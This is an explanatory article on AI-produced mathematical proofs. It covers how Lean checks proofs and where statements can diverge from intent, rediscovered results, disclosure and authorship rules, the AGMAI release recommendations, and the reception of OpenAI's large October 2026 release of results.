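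The model then suggested proof routes, candidate properties and possible counterexamples. The researchers tested these by hand calculation or small numerical experiments, discarded what failed and rewrote the rest as precise statements with proofs. One result bounds the number of steps by a constant times √*N* log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error, so each extra digit of precision takes about the same number of steps.

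They found validation one of the hardest stages to hand over to a model. A model can propose and code a test, but a person has to decide whether a hidden assumption remains. They have not tested the workflow outside their own case studies.

The more people rewrite a model's proof before publication, the less readers can tell from the paper what the model wrote. Specialists shortened the model's arguments for Erdős Problem 1196 and the unit distance problem, and Knuth had to write the proof for Claude's cycles himself.

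### What a reader checks and what Lean checks

An expert reading a prose proof checks its logic and also considers whether the theorem is the one people wanted, whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether the method is familiar. Experts still miss errors, especially in parts that look like routine extensions, as Jang and Ryu did with the partial results they later withdrew.

Lean is much more reliable on the logic because a computer checks every step, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

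Small details can make a theorem stated in Lean differ from the intended one. For example, Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. The simple lower bound for the subset-sum problem is (2ⁿ − 1)/*n*, which is 3.75 for four numbers, so the largest number must be at least 4. If someone enters that formula using natural-number division, Lean evaluates it as 3. The resulting proof would be valid, but it would only show that the largest number is at least 3.

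A worse mistake is to include assumptions that contradict one another. No object satisfies them, so every conclusion about such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Hidden axioms are easier to deal with. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, a commenter on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog worried that a million lines of Lean might contain an axiom equivalent to the result. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Comparator, the program that FrontierMath Erdős uses, rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond those allowed.

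Comparing the statements gets harder as the formal statement and its definitions get longer, but the length of the proof hardly matters. Leech and colleagues give the example of a paper in OpenAI's October 2026 release that proves, over 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A statement that needs many new definitions takes much more care to check.

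### Correct proofs that were already in print

A model's proof can be correct but already published. GPT-5 gave the computer scientists Parikshit Gopalan and Venkatesan Guruswami a correct proof about clique-avoiding codes, but they later found the same proof in a paper published three years earlier. The collection by Bubeck and colleagues presents the case as "a cautionary tale".

A clique is a group of points in which every two are linked. A code of this kind consists of all the graphs on *n* fixed points that pass a set of parity checks. Each check covers some of the possible links, and a graph passes if it contains an even number of them. The code avoids cliques if no clique of two or more points passes every check.

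With three points, one parity check on all three links is enough, because a clique of two points has one link and a clique of three has three, both odd numbers. With four points, the code needs a second check, because the largest clique has six links, an even number, and so passes a check on all the links.

Proofs about such codes can be short, which makes it easier for two people, or a person and a model, to arrive at the same one. For example, the proof that the number of checks must be at least *n*/2, rounded down, takes only a few lines. A group of points corresponds to *n* bits, one for each point. For each check, the number of named links inside the group is a sum of products of two bits, which is a polynomial of degree 2. If the code avoids cliques, the only groups that pass every check are the empty group and the *n* single points, *n* + 1 in total.

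By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of groups that pass is even whenever the degrees of the polynomials add up to less than *n*. If *n* is even, *n* + 1 is odd, so the degrees must add up to at least *n*, which takes at least *n*/2 checks. If *n* is odd, the same argument applies after removing one point.

Rereading such a proof would not reveal that somebody had already published it.

Another case became public in October 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Erdős Problem 339 was too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

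Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

### What a literature search is worth

The ten references were useful, even though the announcement was wrong. They corrected the catalogue, credited the original authors and saved other people from working on solved problems. Howlett reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding existing work. In one case, Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that settled Problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't realised it.

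Models are good at finding existing results partly because they can match ideas that different fields describe in different words. Bubeck and colleagues devote a chapter of their collection to such searches. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him finish a proof he was stuck on. Finding such a result is a mathematical contribution, though credit for the result itself belongs to its author.

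A search that finds no existing answer does not prove that none exists. The organisers of First Proof tested their opening problems on models to check that no answers were available, but contestants soon found a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem on an archived copy of his website that he had overlooked.

It therefore makes sense to search the literature again once there is a proof, because the proof provides new search terms. Even if the problem has never appeared in print under its present name, the main lemma may have. In the clique case, the older paper contained the same argument, so a search for the method had a good chance of finding it.

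### Recording who did what

Authors have tried several ways to record a model's part in their work.

| Method | Example | What a reader learns | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every paragraph and link the transcripts | Johannes Schmitt | Who wrote each passage, and from which prompt | How much selecting and correcting a person did |
| Give the origin of every statement | The Grover study | Which results come from an earlier article | Whether a person or a model proposed them |
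| Name the model as a co-author | Paata Ivanisvili | That its part was large | Which part it was |
| Mention the model in the acknowledgements | Many papers | That the authors used a model | What it contributed |

Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, published the most detailed record. His paper on a problem in algebraic geometry combines proofs from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, passages written by Claude, and Lean proofs that Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 helped to produce. He labelled each paragraph as human or AI and linked the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that such labelling takes time, and that it is hard to say whose work a passage is when a person wrote the prompt and a model wrote the answer. The links are more informative than the labels because readers can use them to judge authorship for themselves.

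Full transcripts also preserve failures. In a physics case from the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro first claimed that an equation describing waves around a black hole had no symmetries beyond trivial ones. It found the correct symmetries only after the researcher gave it a simpler version of the problem as a warm-up. A paper with only the final formulas would have left out the warm-up that led the model to them.

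The Grover study has a table that marks each statement as new, reproduced from a companion article or adapted from it. This prevents the same theorem from being presented as new twice, but it does not separate human ideas from the model's. To tell those apart, a reader has to check the prompts and failed attempts in the appendix.

Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, named ChatGPT as a co-author. This credits the model prominently, but co-authors are normally expected to answer for mistakes, which a model cannot do.

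Acknowledgements are quick to write and commit the authors to very little. Even a paper that discusses its AI use may be vague about the model's part in the main idea, as the proof of the Boolean function conjecture is.

### Rules on authorship

Since January 2023, the preprint server arXiv, where most new mathematics papers first appear, has told authors to report significant use of generative AI tools and not to list the tools as authors. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and the publisher Springer Nature took the same position on authorship in early 2023, because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. They also expect authors to disclose their use of the tools, though the details differ between journals.

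The rules determine who can be an author, but they don't require transcripts, prompts or a list of which ideas came from the model. All the methods in the table satisfy the rules except naming a model as a co-author.

In June 2026 a group formed at a workshop in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, attribute earlier research properly and remain responsible for correctness. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,360 people signed it. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* adds that policies requiring extra scrutiny of AI proofs could help catch their subtle errors.

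The declaration's most disputed recommendation is to "affirm the humanity of authorship", meaning that credit and responsibility continue to belong to people. According to *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that it accepted responsibility for the correctness of its results but rejected this recommendation. In *mathematics is not rational really*, Silicon Reckoner reports that Timothy Gowers gave the same passage as a reason for not endorsing the declaration.

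When a model finds a proof alone, a person who has studied the proof can take responsibility for it, but claiming credit for finding it would be misleading.

In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue that the same standards of correctness should apply whatever tool an author used, and that authorship and recognition need rethinking. They also warn that blanket bans would push AI use into less visible settings. This is a serious objection to rules that penalise disclosure, since authors who expect a harsher review have a reason not to disclose AI use.

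### What the advisory group recommended

The existing rules assume that a paper's authors understand it. In September 2026, OpenAI had many results that nobody outside the company had seen and that its own staff did not necessarily understand. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that a model whose training began on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

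OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Gowers, Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members receive no payment and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

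AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the document is for companies that continue to do so. AGMAI had asked mathematicians for their views, and it reports that a clear plurality of the more than 600 who replied supported the recommendations. Respondents chose whether to answer, so they may not represent the whole field.

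If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should do the following:

- search the literature for every idea in the proof and cite the earlier papers, even if the model found the idea independently
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terms
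- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof where possible, or say clearly how much of it has a formal version
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve

Companies should also pay for the work of understanding the results, but AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to spend the money. It does not want the companies to direct the research that follows.

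These recommendations address most of the problems with announced successes, including unreported failures, undisclosed costs and unclear human guidance. Rules for individual authors could not do this, because only the company knows how many attempts failed. But the group has no power to enforce its recommendations.

### How OpenAI applied the recommendations

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* cites AGMAI's recommendations as an influence on the release.

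| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Do not test advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an unreleased model |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking for one hosted by the community |
| Give the prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Gave them for ten results |
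| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave estimates of computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Formalise the proofs where possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Report failures | Reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

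The count of attempted problems was the biggest improvement on earlier announcements. It puts the 372 results at about 9% of attempts, which Leech and colleagues contrast with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They note that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all attempts. A further 27% of the 372 were special cases.

The computing figure covers only the successful results. If each failed attempt also took about three hours, the 4,000 failures would total 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

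According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. If so, publishing all the prompts would have taken little extra work, and readers could have checked how much mathematics they contained. The theorem on the zeta function was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure, so the average for that procedure may not apply to it.

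*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 50 papers in combinatorics and 73 in theoretical computer science, which together make up a large share of the release. Judging by its title, one paper claims that five colours are not enough for the plane. If that is correct, the answer to the colouring problem on Bloom's list is six or seven. Another paper is about the Courtade–Kumar conjecture on Boolean functions. The index quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

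Within four days, there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics, but they wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. An error in one paper can also undermine others in the same release that depend on it. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers in the release, both unconfirmed at the time.

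### Credit, checking and access

Mathematicians disagree about whether releases like this help their subject. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) denied that the release was an advance and called it "a demonstration of power". It objected that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

OpenAI ignored that request, so the objection to how it produced the results is fair. The objection to releasing so many at once is weaker, because AGMAI also asks companies to publish significant results as soon as possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mocked the association's remark that mathematicians had not asked for this work by imagining Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan. He still thinks mathematicians should press the companies to behave better.

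The sharpest dispute over credit concerned the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on it for a year with help from AI agents. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that it started work on September 1 after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was related to Alpöge. Woit proposes that anyone who publishes a result obtained with AI should explain how they got it, as experimental scientists describe their experiments. Disclosing dates, prompts and training data would help settle questions of priority.

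One commenter replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to document how an idea came to them. Woit answered that reproducibility was not his point, and that the community needs to understand the new tools to decide how to use them and how to treat their results. Peter Shor, a mathematician at MIT, added that disputes of this kind are older than AI. He knew of a researcher who had mentioned a problem and an approach to someone elsewhere, and that person soon posted a similar result.

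Using someone's technique is different from taking over a problem, and it doesn't always cause resentment. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a construction from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and was stunned that the same trick worked for both. But First Proof's reviewers found the citations in many AI-written answers inadequate, so other mathematicians' work may go unacknowledged.

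Checking proofs is a burden even when most of them are right. Simanaitis (2026), citing a New York Times report, writes that journal editors were already complaining in June about plausible AI-written papers with hard-to-find errors. Lauren Williams of Harvard, who helped to organise First Proof, told Howlett that a model will produce a confident solution about 90% of the time. A model takes minutes or hours to write a solution, but a referee may need weeks to check it.

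In August, OpenAI had a good answer to concerns about checking, because each of the ten results it had announced came with a Lean certificate. In October, more than half of the problems had no complete Lean proof, so much of the checking fell to mathematicians who had not volunteered for it. Even with complete Lean proofs, mathematicians would still need to understand the results. Aaronson expects that they could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results, but only after doing so.

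The remaining complaint is about unequal access to the models. The mathematician Matteo Capucci, summarising AGMAI's advice with approval, wrote that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models (Capucci, 2026). *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) describes the aim as preventing a hierarchy within world science. OpenAI replied in its October announcement that it wanted scientists to have these capabilities and was working to release the model responsibly.

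If the model were available, money would not be the main obstacle to using it. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average result costs $100 to $1,000. Even with ten failures for each success, many mathematics departments could afford that. Until the model is available, only OpenAI can choose which problems it attempts.
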